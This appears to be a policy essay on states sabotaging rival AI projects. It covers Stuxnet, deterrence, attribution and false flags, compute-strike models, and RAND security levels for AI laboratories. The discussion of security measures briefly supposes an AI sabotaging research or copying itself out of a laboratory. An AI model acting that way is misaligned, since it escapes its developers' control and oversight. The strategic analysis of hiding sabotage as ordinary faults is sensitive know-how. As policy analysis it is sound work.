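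The evidence that Stuxnet broke the centrifuges at Natanz is good but indirect. Settings in the code closely match the IR-1 centrifuge, and the breakages came at about the right time. President Ahmadinejad admitted that malicious software had caused problems for "a limited number of our centrifuges". However, the IAEA did not know exactly which control equipment Natanz used. Albright and colleagues also considered a manufacturing fault, though this would not explain why the centrifuges took so long to fail. The part of the plant that suffered most was already having problems, and the number of its cascades enriching uranium fell from twelve in June 2009 to six by November.

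Estimates of how long the cyberattack delayed Iran's nuclear program vary widely. Vićić and colleagues put the disruption at less than a year, and Langner estimates two years. Michael Hayden, a former director of both the CIA and the National Security Agency, estimated two to three years, according to the book chapter *Strategic Cyber Effects*. But *What Cyber Attack?* (Jones, 2011), an analysis of IAEA data from February 2011, found that Iran's production of enriched uranium appeared steady. Iran's stockpile of low-enriched uranium grew almost tenfold between 2008 and 2013, from 839 to 8,271 kilograms, according to the Cato Institute, an American think tank.

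These findings can be reconciled, because Iran could have been producing steadily while falling behind its own plans. Albright, Brannan and Walrond said in a February 2011 update, reported by the newspaper Dawn, that the attack had delayed the plant's expansion and used up scarce replacement centrifuges, but had not slowed the accumulation of enriched uranium. Outsiders do not know Iran's plans, so any estimate of the delay rests on a guess about how fast the programme would otherwise have grown. The shorter estimate fits the production record better. Hayden had also led two of the agencies that Aanonsen names as taking part in the operation, so he was not a neutral judge.

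### The dispute over whether it worked

Some scholars doubt that Stuxnet achieved much. *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (Barzashka, 2013) calls the evidence of its impact "circumstantial and inconclusive" and argues that the 2009 version was neither very effective nor well timed. Barzashka thinks the attack may even have benefited Iran on balance. That could be true if it exposed weaknesses that Iran then fixed, but the claim is hard to show without knowing how the nuclear programme would have fared otherwise.

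Rebecca Slayton, who studies technology and international security, estimates in an exchange on the scholarly forum ISSF that the attackers spent hundreds of millions of dollars and Iran only tens of millions. A policy brief based on her work, published by Harvard's Belfer Center, concludes that sabotaging machinery is often more expensive than preventing the sabotage. Slayton adds, however, that both sides seemed to value the nuclear programme at around $10 billion a year, so neither was likely to worry much about the cost. At that valuation, an attack costing $500 million would pay for itself if it delayed the programme by 18 days. The operation could therefore be worth repeating even if it was expensive and achieved little by military standards.

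The political scientist Jon Lindsay thinks the complexity of building Stuxnet shows that cyber offence is harder, and defence more feasible, than people commonly assume. He also concludes that such weapons slightly increase the advantage of strong states over weak ones. This makes Stuxnet an imperfect guide to sabotage between the United States and China, since either country would be attacking a rival with far better engineers than Iran had and the means to respond in kind.

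In another respect, Stuxnet may understate how much sabotage could set back an AI project. Langner observes that Iran was following a long-term strategy, so a lost year did it little harm. In a close AI race, even a few months could change who finishes first.

### Sabotage that works through self-doubt

Vićić and colleagues argue that Stuxnet's main effect was on Iran's confidence. Engineers at Natanz could not explain why their machines kept breaking, and some were fired. If Iranian leaders came to believe that their scientists might never succeed, the programme would have seemed less worth the sanctions it attracted.

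Their mathematical model isolates this effect by assuming that sabotage does no physical damage at all. It only makes the target's chance of success look smaller than it is. A state that suffers such sabotage gives up if its true chance of success is below

*b*\* = *S* / (*V* × (*q* + (1 − *q*) / (1 + γ)))

where *V* is the value of success, *S* is the cost of the sanctions, *q* is the probability that the target assigns to sabotage, and γ measures how badly the sabotage distorts the picture. When γ is 1, the project looks half as likely to succeed as it really is.

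Suppose success is worth 100 to a state and sanctions would cost it 30. Without sabotage, the state gives up if its chance of success is below 30%. If sabotage halves the apparent chance and the state doesn't suspect it, the threshold rises to 60%, because a true chance of 60% looks like 30%. If the state thinks sabotage is as likely as not, the threshold is 40%. If it is certain of sabotage, it corrects for the distortion completely and the threshold returns to 30%. The attacker then gains nothing but may have to keep attacking, because if it stopped, the state would still be correcting for sabotage and would overestimate its chance of success.

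Iran did become more willing to talk. It held secret discussions with the Obama administration and signed a nuclear agreement in 2015. Aanonsen notes that several accounts credit Stuxnet with helping to bring Iran to the table, but Vićić and colleagues concede that nobody can know what would have happened without it. The timing also complicates the claim, because Iran knew about the malware by late 2010, so for most of the negotiations its engineers could blame it for their failures. Vićić and colleagues reply that the talks had gathered their own momentum by then. Sanctions are a simpler explanation, and the evidence does not separate their effect from that of Stuxnet.

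An AI laboratory could suffer from the same kind of doubt, since new models often perform worse than their developers expected for reasons that take weeks to find. But the effect depends on the target not expecting sabotage, and a state that publicly threatens to sabotage its rivals' training runs gives them reason to check for it when a run goes wrong.

### How Iran adapted

Iran quickly replaced the broken centrifuges with hundreds of new machines despite international sanctions, according to Daily Alert's *Iran's Natanz Nuclear Facility Recovered Quickly from Stuxnet Cyberattack* (2011), a summary of press coverage. Albright, Stricker and Walrond (2010), in *IAEA Iran Safeguards Report*, ask whether Stuxnet also caused a later, unexplained halt to enrichment in November 2010.

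Iran also invested in its own cyber forces. In 2012, it deployed the Shamoon malware, which destroyed data on more than 35,000 computers at Saudi Arabia's state oil company. In the same period, it disrupted the online services of American banks. According to Aanonsen, analysts disagree about whether the attack on the banks was a response to Stuxnet or to economic sanctions.

Iranian officials also became much quicker to suspect sabotage. After a fire at Natanz in 2020, Iran accused Israel at once. After a blackout there in 2021, the foreign minister said that Iran would respond by installing more advanced centrifuges. Vićić and colleagues find that the blackout had no apparent effect on the negotiations then under way, as their model predicts. They describe a similar pattern in North Korea, where missile tests kept failing and Kim Jong-un reportedly ordered an investigation into American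 sabotage. He celebrated his engineers instead of blaming them, and the missile programme went on to succeed. Whether the United States sabotaged the tests remains uncertain.

Bombing did not obviously work better than Stuxnet. In June 2025, Israel and the United States did far more physical damage to Iran's nuclear sites than Stuxnet had, but in the following months Iran rejected American terms, moved facilities further underground and began rebuilding. Vićić and colleagues suggest that Stuxnet may have been more effective. The two cases are too different for a firm comparison, since by 2025 the earlier agreement had collapsed and Iran had much less reason to trust another. In both cases, though, the programme survived and Iran became harder to surprise.

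### A model of physical strikes

One researcher has modelled how long the United States and China could delay each other's AI development by destroying computing power. The model covers only physical strikes, and its author says nobody knows how effective cyberattacks would be. No comparable public estimate for cyber sabotage appears to exist. The model is still useful because it shows how quickly a project can recover even after losing most of its hardware.

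The model starts with the level of "effective" computing power that a country would need to build a superhuman AI researcher or a superintelligence. This measure counts both chips and algorithms, so an algorithm that needs half as much computation doubles the effective power of the same hardware. The model then forecasts how many chips each country will have and how fast its algorithms will improve. The speed of improvement depends partly on the computing power available for experiments. Finally, the model removes some of the chips and calculates how much later the country would reach the required level.

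The mildest strikes hit either the largest data centres or the chip supply chain. Destroying as much as 90% of a country's existing computing power has little effect, because the country is adding so much more each year. Suppose it has 100 units of computing power and will add 100 in the next year and 200 in the year after. If a strike destroys 90 units, the country has 110 after one year instead of 200, and 310 after two years instead of 400. Its shortfall shrinks from 90% to 45% and then to about 23%, without any special effort to recover.

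Strikes on the chip factories can cause nearly ten times as much delay at their peak. But they work best early, when most of the chips the project needs do not yet exist and there is little proof that AI is dangerous enough to justify an attack. By the time powerful systems appear, their owner already has most of the hardware it needs. Attacking the data centres and the factories together makes the effect last longer. The most extreme scenario adds a campaign that destroys 90% of new computing power every month.

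Even so, no strike in the last year before superintelligence delayed the project by more than three years. Across the scenarios, the author suggests treating physical sabotage as a delay of roughly one to five years. A country that is determined to continue will eventually build superintelligence, because it can replace its chips, use the remaining ones better and keep the research it has already done.

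The target can also recover much of the lost time by giving its surviving computing power to its leading laboratory. The model assumes that the government gives the laboratory 90% of what remains and of everything built afterwards, all for AI research. This nearly cancels the effect of a combined strike on data centres and factories. After a weaker attack on the supply chain alone, the laboratory could end up with more computing power than it would have had without the attack. A blockade of Taiwan, which makes most of the best chips, might therefore speed up the American project instead of slowing it.

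A company could make a smaller adjustment on its own by moving computing power from customers to research. In the model, the leading laboratory initially uses 37% of its computing power to serve customers, so it could lose a third of its total and still keep all its research running. It would lose the income from the customers it turned away.

These results depend on the target continuing to build at the planned pace. But attacks would frighten investors and insurers, and the author accepts that governments might have to pay for new data centres themselves. A country that could not or would not pay would face a longer delay. The strikes would also have to hit several dozen sites in a nuclear-armed country, which few leaders would attempt.

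The figures are a reasonable upper limit for cyberattacks on power, cooling and hardware, since switching off a data centre does less harm than destroying it. They are a less certain limit for hidden corruption, which can waste months of work on chips that seem to be running normally. The model does not account for a laboratory losing trust in its own results.

### Comparing the delay with a rival's lead

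A simple example shows what a set of cyberattacks might achieve. The numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose a state has six separate ways into a rival's AI project. Each has a 50% chance of working, and each success costs the rival two months. If the delays add up, the expected total is

6 × 0.5 × 2 = 6 months

Whether the setback matters depends on how far behind the attacker is. Wildeford and Delaney judged China to be six months behind in 2025. An attacker in that position would draw level on average, with a 66% chance of gaining at least the six months it needs. An attacker a year behind would need all six attacks to succeed, and the chance of that is 1 in 64.

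The calculation also assumes that the attacks succeed or fail independently. If all six rely on the same software, a single patch could block them all. The expected delay might still be six months, but the chance of causing no delay would rise from under 2% to 50%, which would matter to a government planning its security around such attacks.

Suppose that the first attack leads the target to search its systems and close half of the remaining ways in. The first attack still produces an expected delay of one month. An average of two and a half of the other five ways in remain, and they add two and a half months. The total expected delay falls from six months to three and a half, so an attacker that began six months behind would still be two and a half months behind. If the target closed half of the remaining ways in after every attack, the total would fall below three months.

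The attacker could avoid this by launching all six attacks at once, before the target can respond, but then the delays would overlap. Six simultaneous two-month stoppages would delay the project by about two months, not twelve, unless some of the damage appears only after the rest has been repaired. Spreading the attacks out makes the delays add up but gives the target time to adapt.

Retaliation could cancel the gain. If the victim responds with sabotage that delays the attacker's project by three and a half months, the original six-month gap returns and both projects finish later.

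## How can a state deter sabotage of its own AI projects?

A government can threaten to punish anyone who sabotages its AI projects, or it can make sabotage less likely to succeed. To punish an attacker, it must discover that an attack took place and who was behind it, which is especially hard when the damage looks like an ordinary fault. Stronger defences avoid this problem, but some strategists think they would make conflict more likely.

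### What to threaten

A moderate punishment that the attacker expects can work better than a severe one that it considers unlikely, because the probability of retaliation matters as much as the harm it would do. Suppose sabotage would bring the attacker a gain of 10. Sanctions that would inflict a loss of 20 will deter it if their probability is 80%, because the expected loss is 16. A military strike that would inflict a loss of 100 will not deter it if the probability is 5%, because the expected loss is only 5.

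The most obvious target for retaliation is the attacker's own AI project. Damaging it seems proportionate and offsets some of the time the attacker hoped to gain. But an attacker with a weak AI programme has little to lose from this, so the victim would have to threaten something else, such as the attacker's trade.

In *AI Security Priorities* (July 2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues call for a US strategy to deter the theft and sabotage of AI. Their agenda draws on more than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society, who ranked such a strategy as the most important of the priorities they considered. The strategy was not on their list of the ten most cost-effective priorities, which also took difficulty into account.

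The strategy would combine a detailed, largely classified plan with a short public declaration. The plan would guide officials in responding to different acts, such as stealing a model, sabotaging a data centre, attacking a supplier or coercing staff. The declaration would warn rivals of consequences without specifying them. According to Blagden, declaring a low, vague threshold for retaliation deters more attacks but makes unwanted escalation more likely, while declaring a high, explicit one lets rivals know how much they can do without provoking retaliation. A declaration could also backfire by advertising that AI projects are both valuable and vulnerable, as Gekker and colleagues acknowledge.

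Private ownership of AI projects also complicates the threat of retaliation. A rival may doubt that a government would risk a confrontation over damage to a company. The government cannot punish an attack it never hears about, and a company may prefer to keep a breach from its customers and investors. The strategy would therefore have to specify what companies must do and what help they would get in return.

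In July 2026, according to Gekker and colleagues, the United States had not said how it would respond to such attacks, and no office was responsible for working out a response. A presidential memorandum of October 2024 had made it official policy to protect American AI from foreign intelligence services, but a rival cannot infer from such a policy what consequences an attack would bring. The government has since shown it is willing to name culprits. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six China-based firms of copying the abilities of American models on a large scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). But copying leaves the original model intact, and companies may be easier to accuse than a foreign government.

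### Doubt about the culprit

Uncertainty about who carried out an act of sabotage lowers the chance that the culprit will be punished. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2019) uses a mathematical model to explore the less obvious effects of this uncertainty when there are several suspects.

In the model, one of several potential attackers may get an opportunity to strike, and decides whether to take it. The defender then receives evidence that can mislead it in three ways. A false alarm suggests an attack that never happened, a detection failure hides a real one, and a misidentification points to the wrong state. The defender wants to punish only the guilty, so it retaliates against a suspect when

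β > 1 − *y*

where β is the probability that the suspect is guilty, given the evidence, and *y* is the benefit to the defender of punishing a guilty state. Punishing an innocent state brings 1 less than this, which is a net loss when *y* is below 1. If *y* is 0.4, the defender needs to be more than 60% sure.

A potential attacker, for its part, strikes if

*x* > *P*(punishment if it attacks) − *P*(punishment if it does not)

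where *x* is its gain from attacking, measured against a cost of punishment of 1. What matters is how much an attack would increase its chance of punishment. If that chance is 50% when it attacks and 20% when it does not, only the difference of 30 percentage points deters it. False alarms therefore weaken deterrence, because a state that expects blame anyway has less reason to behave.

When several states could attack, one state's aggression makes the others harder to blame. Suppose that states A and B are equally likely to attack, and that forensic evidence identifies the right one 70% of the time. When the evidence points to B, the defender is 70% sure and retaliates. Now suppose that A becomes three times as likely to attack as B. Evidence pointing to B is now more likely to be wrong, and the probability that B is guilty falls to 44%. The defender is no longer sure enough to retaliate,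 so B has less reason to hold back. The effect depends on the states' relative aggressiveness, so if both had doubled their attacks instead, the probability would have stayed at 70%.

States can also deliberately make an attack look like the work of a notorious rival, which is called a false-flag operation. American officials believe that Russian military intelligence disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea using North Korean internet addresses. North Korea was a plausible culprit because of its earlier hacks. The model predicts this choice, since the best states to imitate are aggressive ones whose attacks are easy to detect and trace. If an American AI project were sabotaged, China would be the obvious suspect and therefore an obvious state to frame.

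In 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible military action against Iraq, investigators mistakenly attributed a series of intrusions into American military networks to the Iraqis. They traced the attacks to Abu Dhabi and sent a strike team, which found only servers relaying the traffic. The hackers were two 16-year-olds in San Francisco and an 18-year-old Israeli.

### How better detection can backfire

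Some improvements in attribution always strengthen deterrence in the model, such as reducing false alarms and detecting more attacks whose perpetrators are easy to identify. But detecting more attacks whose perpetrators are hard to identify can weaken deterrence.

In an invented example that satisfies the model's conditions, A's attacks always leave a particular trace and B's leave none. The defender punishes A whenever it finds the trace, so A attacks only 6 times per period, while B attacks 12 times without being caught. The defender then installs better sensors, which also detect B's attacks but cannot tell them from A's. Without fear of punishment, A would attack 14 times, so a detected attack would have a 54% chance of coming from A and a 46% chance of coming from B. A defender that must be more than 60% sure before punishing would therefore punish neither. A's attacks rise to 14, B's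 stay at 12, and the total rises from 18 to 26.

Seeking more certainty about who is responsible can also leave more attacks unpunished. For example, if the evidence in each of 100 incidents gives a 70% chance that state A is guilty, a defender that requires 60% confidence retaliates every time. If further investigation proves A's guilt in 40 of the incidents but lowers the probability to 50% in the other 60, the defender retaliates only in the 40 proven cases. This spares A 30 undeserved punishments, but it also leaves 30 of A's 70 attacks unpunished.

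A defender can overcome its hesitation to retaliate by committing in advance to when it will do so. Baliga and colleagues find that this commitment makes every potential attacker less likely to strike, even though the defender should not promise to retaliate more in every case. As attacks become rarer, weak evidence of an attack is more often a false alarm, so the defender may do better to ignore it.

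This finding supports the proposal for an AI deterrence strategy, but it also suggests that the classified plan is not enough, because a commitment deters only those who know about it. The government would need to declare publicly at least that it will act on a highly probable attribution, without waiting for proof that would satisfy everyone. This matters because, as Gekker and colleagues observe, the United States can usually identify who carried out a major cyberattack but finds it harder to produce convincing public evidence.

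The model gives less support to a graduated set of responses. Gaining a more destructive means of retaliation always helps the defender, but gaining a milder one can undermine deterrence, because the defender may use it instead of a harsher one. But Baliga and colleagues leave out the danger of escalation, which is the main reason for nuclear-armed states to want milder options against each other.

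They also advise defenders to direct extra retaliation at the states they can most easily deter, even if other states are more aggressive. Threats won't stop a government that is determined to sabotage a rival's AI whatever the punishment, but they may have more effect on a state that is tempted to join in because it expects someone else to be blamed.

### Threatening what the attacker wants

Blagden proposes retaliating against an interest that all the suspects share, which requires the victim to know what that interest is. He argues that an attacker reveals this interest when it uses coercion, because it has to make clear what change in behaviour it wants.

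The argument applies better to open coercion than to quiet sabotage. A state that damages an AI project as a warning has to explain the warning, which exposes its interests, but a state that only wants to gain time doesn't need the victim to change its behaviour or even to know about the attack. Blagden accepts that Stuxnet was covert attrition of this kind, but replies that its creators later exploited the damage in their dealings with Iran. In his view, Iran's real difficulty was that it lacked the military means to credibly threaten the security of America's allies in the Middle East.

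A state that sabotages a rival's AI project might similarly use its lead to make demands. By then, the victim may be too far behind to punish it.

Blagden also suggests that a state being framed for an attack could prove its innocence by publicly abandoning the aim that the attack seemed to serve. In an AI race, this might mean pausing its own project for as long as the damage had delayed its rival's. Few governments would do that, and an innocent one might refuse as firmly as a guilty one, so the test would be a poor guide in the cases where the victim needed it most.

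### Punishing sabotage that looks like a fault

Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs are partly random and have unpredictable results even when nothing is wrong, which makes it easier for an attacker to hide sabotage. The victim has to establish that sabotage occurred before it can try to identify the attacker.

Suppose sabotage causes one in 20 disappointing training runs. A check flags 90% of the sabotaged runs, but also 10% of the others. There is then a 32% chance that a flagged run was sabotaged, because innocent failures are much more common. If a second, independent check of the same accuracy also flags the run, the chance rises to 81%. If investigators are 70% sure which state would be responsible for any sabotage, the chance that this state sabotaged the run is 57%. A government that needed to be more than 60% sure would still not retaliate.

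A state that suspects sabotage could wait for more evidence. European researchers, not Iran, discovered the Stuxnet malware, after it had infected computers around the world. Malware written to sabotage a single laboratory might never spread and be discovered this way, and if it were, the AI race might already be over.

A government could threaten to punish any intrusion into the systems that train its most advanced models, whether or not it found damage. It would have to prove only that someone had broken in. But states constantly spy on one another, and a government that does so itself would have trouble convincing others that it would retaliate severely for spying. The threat might be credible if it covered only a few especially sensitive systems and the punishment were moderate.

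The most promising approach is to make sabotage easier to distinguish from bad luck. Developers can keep records that an intruder can't alter, regularly compare their systems with a trusted copy, and repeat suspicious parts of a training run on separate machines. These measures reduce false alarms, which strengthens deterrence in the model of Baliga and colleagues. They also limit the damage from sabotage, even if nobody is punished.

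### Security levels for AI

The best-known scale for the security of AI companies is in RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its makers' restrictions. The scale has five levels, each designed to stop a more capable kind of attacker than the last. The table combines short definitions of the levels, taken from *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), with some of RAND's recommended measures.

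| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication and regular software updates |
| 2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted efforts | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; outside security reviews |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Few copies of the weights; staff can use them but not copy them freely |
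| 4 | Standard operations by the leading state hackers | Isolated storage; hardware that limits how much data can leave |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; supervised access for everyone |

One such measure is to limit how much data can leave the server that holds a model's weights. In one of RAND's examples, the limit is 400 kilobytes an hour, so stealing a one-terabyte model would take about 285 years. Even if a thief could compress the model to a tenth of its size, the theft would take more than 28 years.

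The same limit does little to stop sabotage, because an attacker may need to send in only a small piece of code. RAND deliberately restricted the scale to theft and left out attacks that corrupt a model or make it unavailable, so a high score does not mean that a project is safe from sabotage. Level 5 could prolong some stoppages, because it forbids staff from connecting outside devices to the isolated network, even to fix a critical fault.

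*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a newer standard, does include sabotage. It is a first draft of what level 5 would require, written for a non-profit task force that wants American laboratories to be able to reach that level by 2028 or 2029. The imagined attacker has the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

Under the draft, the chips that train and run the most sensitive models would accept only approved, digitally signed code, and two people would have to authorise any sensitive operation. Companies would vet staff through a process modelled on government security clearances, although Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private companies can do this well enough without government help. Developers would also have to screen all outside data for material planted to corrupt a model, but Thiergart and colleagues admit that no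 existing method can reliably catch a sophisticated attacker's work.

Some of these measures conflict with other defenses. The draft would confine each store of sensitive weights to a single building and require staff to carry large transfers on encrypted physical media, which might make it impractical to train one model across several distant sites. Spreading the work out would protect a project from missiles and power cuts, so a government might have to choose which kind of attack to guard against.

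Leading companies are a long way from level 5. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, cites a Financial Times report of 4 December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3, according to two people familiar with the matter. A mid-2026 essay, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, gives a similar estimate for leading companies as a group. It credits Anthropic with some level 4 measures, such as allowing only approved programs to run, but also describes how an unauthorised group got into the company's restricted Mythos Preview model in April 2026 through access meant for a contractor.

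RAND considered level 5 impossible to achieve in 2024. The experts it interviewed disagreed about whether level 5 was the right goal. Some thought the measures for level 3 would be enough against any attacker, while others believed nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. If the pessimists are right, better security could still deter some attacks by making them slower and more expensive, but it would not stop a government that feared for its survival.

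### The case for staying vulnerable

Hendrycks and colleagues, who proposed MAIM, want states to agree not to fortify their data centres, so that each can still stop the other from achieving dominance. They draw an analogy with the history of missile defence. Suppose a state has 1,000 missiles and its enemy destroys 900 of them in a surprise attack. If the enemy also has a shield that stops 90 of the remaining 100, only 10 get through, and the enemy may decide that striking first is worth the risk. The United States and the Soviet Union limited such shields in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972.

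They also consider fortification impractical. Building a large data centre underground could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Keeping out the best foreign spies would take years and force companies to dismiss many of their researchers, because Chinese nationals make up more than a tenth of those at most American AI companies. They still see a use for an agreement not to fortify, because even a rumour of fortification could alarm a rival.

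Nuclear history can support either leaving AI projects exposed to sabotage or protecting them. The superpowers left their cities exposed but protected their missiles in silos and submarines, because weapons that could survive an attack reduced the temptation to strike first. An AI project resembles a city because it is valuable and a rival can threaten it, but it also resembles a missile force because its owner may need it to avoid domination. Protecting AI projects would therefore reassure two states that were roughly level in AI, but alarm one that was about to fall far behind.

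An agreement to leave AI projects vulnerable to cyberattack would be harder to verify than the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Satellites could see the large radars and launch sites that missile defence required. They might spot an underground data centre, but they could not show whether a laboratory had improved its network security. A rival could find that out only by inspecting the laboratory or trying to break in.

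Security researchers such as Thiergart and colleagues, by contrast, expect foreign states to try to steal or stop AI that can automate research, and they want laboratories to be able to resist. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to make this possible. Some advocates of stronger security have a commercial interest in it, as Gekker and colleagues disclose for the co-authors who work for the security company Irregular. But Thiergart and colleagues also argue that many of the measures that keep foreign hackers out would help to stop an AI from sabotaging research or copying itself out of the laboratory, which should appeal to supporters of MAIM.

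### Can a laboratory keep out criminals but not states?

Hendrycks and colleagues want laboratories to withstand well-resourced terrorists and disloyal employees. This standard is close to RAND's security level 3, so their preferred balance is roughly the current one.

Holding security at that level would be difficult even if the level were fixed, and it will probably change. Nevo expects AI to make attackers with few resources more dangerous, so measures that stop criminals today may not stop them in a few years. A laboratory that kept improving its defences against criminals would also become harder for states to break into, unless the states improved at least as quickly. States also recruit insiders and may conceal whom those insiders work for, so a programme that catches disloyal employees will also catch some foreign agents.

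Protecting some parts of a project more than others might separate the two aims better. Criminals and terrorists have the most to gain from stealing the weights, while a state that wants to delay a project can attack its power or cooling. A laboratory could therefore guard its weights at level 5 and leave its power supply exposed. Terrorists would then find it very hard to obtain the model, but rival states could still interrupt the laboratory's work.

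But better network security would also keep out the spies MAIM relies on to tell states what their rivals are building, so inspectors would have to replace them. It would also remove quieter, less violent forms of sabotage, such as corrupting a training run, and leave mainly blackouts and missile strikes. AI projects would still be vulnerable to these attacks. Hendrycks and colleagues say that no one can currently defend a data centre above ground against hypersonic missiles.

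The transition to full protection could also be dangerous. The level 5 task force wants laboratories to be able to adopt full protection within six months of deciding to do so. A rival that noticed the change might conclude that it had six months left to act. The danger would be smaller if laboratories completed their defences before their AI alarmed rivals. However, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, current trends make it likely that AI will automate AI research before any laboratory reaches level 5.

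## Can a weapon that must stay secret support a threat?

A state that wants to deter a rival by threatening cyberattacks has to convince the rival that the attacks would work. A state can display a missile and still launch it later. But if it reveals a particular exploit, the rival can patch the flaw and make the exploit useless. If the state keeps the exploit secret, the rival may not believe the threat.

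### Concealing and revealing

Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, compare weapons that must stay secret to the device in the film *Dr. Strangelove* that will destroy all life if anyone attacks the Soviet Union. The device deters nobody, because the Soviets have not yet told anyone about it. Unlike the device, an exploit may be useless once the enemy knows about it. A state can claim to have a secret weapon without offering proof, but Green and Long expect the rival to be sceptical.

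In the 1960s, the United States became very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines and had to choose whether to reveal it. It kept the ability secret for fear that the Soviets would make their submarines quieter. A spy ring eventually gave the secret away, the Soviets did make their submarines quieter, and the United States took years to recover some of the ability.

Green and Long argue in *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020) that states are more willing to reveal a secret weapon if they could replace it and if the rival would struggle to counter it. In 1983, after the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner, the United States published intercepted Soviet radio traffic to show that Moscow was lying about it. The interception method was not unique, and the Soviet air defence forces were likely to resist changing their procedures. In the same period, according to East German intelligence sources,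 the United States had a programme called CANOPY WING for disrupting Soviet command systems. It kept the programme secret, apparently because the Soviets could have fixed the weaknesses it relied on fairly easily.

Most exploits are more like CANOPY WING than the radio intercepts, because a patch usually takes little work and a leading AI company can probably change its systems much faster than the Soviet air defence forces could change theirs.

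A state can ease the trade-off between keeping a weapon secret and using it as a threat by revealing what the weapon does but not how it works. In the 1980s, the United States let the Soviets learn that its stealth aircraft were effective but apparently fed them misleading technical details. The CIA reported in 1988 that it had no evidence of a Soviet system to counter the aircraft. *Article Review 145* (Holmes 2020), a review of Green and Long's work, likewise recommends disclosing an ability while hiding the engineering behind it. This is harder with an exploit, because the target's owner can start looking for the flaw as soon as it knows which system is at risk.

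Lindsay and Gartzke conclude that cyber operations are "better used than threatened", while the opposite is true of nuclear weapons. In its 2023 cyber strategy, which Booth and Reddie quote, the US Defense Department likewise found that cyber capabilities held in reserve have little deterrent effect on their own.

### A short and uncertain life

Even an exploit that stays secret may not last. Smeets, in *A matter of time*, argues that cyber weapons differ from other weapons in kind as well as in degree, because they lose the ability to cause harm so easily. How long one lasts depends on the flaw, the route into the target, the payload, and the skill of the attacker and the defender. Smeets concludes that this favours great powers, which are better able to keep replacing the weapons they lose.

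Strategists disagree about how a cyber weapon's short life affects the temptation to attack. Martin Libicki, who studies cyberwar at the US Naval Academy, argued in 2007 that a state should save a cyber weapon, like any surprise, until the state needs it most. Andrew Krepinevich, a defence analyst, feared that a state would feel pressure to attack before it lost its advantage. A simple model shows when each is right.

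### When to use a perishable exploit

Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, consider a state that holds one exploit. Each year it learns how much it would gain by using the exploit now, then decides whether to use it or wait. It knows how often large and small opportunities arise, but not when the next large one will come. The model has five quantities:

- *s*, the stakes, is what the state would gain by using the exploit this year.
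- *w*, the discount, is what a gain of 1 next year is worth today.
- *S*, the stealth, is the chance that the exploit will still work next year if the state uses it now.
- *P*, the persistence, is the chance that it will still work next year if the state does not use it.
- *V* is the value of having a working exploit at the start of a year, before the state learns the stakes.

If the state uses the exploit, it gains *s* now and may be able to use it again, so the total is worth *s* + *wSV*. If it waits, it has only the future value, *wPV*. Using the exploit is therefore better when

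*s* > *T*, where *T* = *wV*(*P* − *S*)

The threshold *T* is the value a state gives up by using the exploit now. Using it lowers the exploit's chance of surviving until next year by *P* − *S*, and a surviving exploit would be worth *wV*.

The value *V* depends in turn on how the state will behave:

*V* = Pr(*s* ≥ *T*) × (E[*s* | *s* ≥ *T*] + *wSV*) + Pr(*s* < *T*) × *wPV*

The first part covers years when the stakes are high enough for the state to use the exploit. It multiplies the probability of such a year by the sum of the average gain in those years and the value of possible reuse. The second part covers the years when the state waits.

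Suppose the stakes are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, with *w* = 0.9, *S* = 0.2 and *P* = 0.9. The exploit has a 90% chance of lasting another year if the state leaves it alone, but only a 20% chance if it uses it. The probability that the stakes reach *T* is then 1 − *T*, and the average gain when they do is (1 + *T*)/2. The two equations become

*T* = 0.63*V*

*V* = (1 − *T*²)/2 + 0.18(1 − *T*)*V* + 0.81*TV*

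Solving them together gives a stakes threshold of about 0.47 and a value of about 0.74. The state should use the exploit in 53% of years and save it in the others. At the threshold, using the exploit and saving it are both worth 0.60.

Stealth makes an exploit more valuable but also makes the state readier to use it. If the chance of surviving use rises from 20% to 60%, the exploit's value rises to 1.20, but the stakes needed to justify using it fall to 0.32. Persistence, the chance that an unused exploit will still work later, also adds value but gives the state more reason to wait. Axelrod and Iliev give an example in which a die roll sets the stakes and using the exploit halves its chance of survival. If its persistence is only 10%, the state should use it immediately, even on a roll of 1. If it never expires while unused, the state should wait for a 4 or higher. Krepinevich's worry therefore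 applies to exploits that are about to expire, while Libicki's advice applies to durable ones that would not survive use.

Waiting also makes sense when a few opportunities are far more valuable than the rest. With the survival chances from the first example, a state whose opportunities are worth the roll of an ordinary die should wait for a 4 or higher. If the six faces are instead worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, it should wait for a 16 or 32. Axelrod and Iliev warn that a country should not judge its vulnerability by the attacks it sees in quiet times, since its enemies may be saving better ones.

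Axelrod and Iliev also give an example of a state acting too early, though with an economic weapon. In September 2010, Japan detained the captain of a Chinese fishing boat near disputed islands. China, which supplied 97% of the world's rare-earth exports, responded by halting exports of these materials, which manufacturers need for electronics and cars. Japan released the captain within three days but then joined other countries in investing in production elsewhere. Axelrod and Iliev think China should have saved this leverage for something more important. They seem to have overestimated how much leverage China had lost, because its customers still depended on its rare earths when it restricted exports again in 2025. To estimate stealth in advance, a state must predict how well the victim will adapt, which is difficult even when the attack is public.

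Smeets objects that a constant survival rate is unrealistic. He would prefer a model like those used to price financial options, with the value crashing when someone else uses the same weapon. This would suit an exploit that several states hold, because any of them could suddenly lose it when another uses it in an attack.

### From timing to threats

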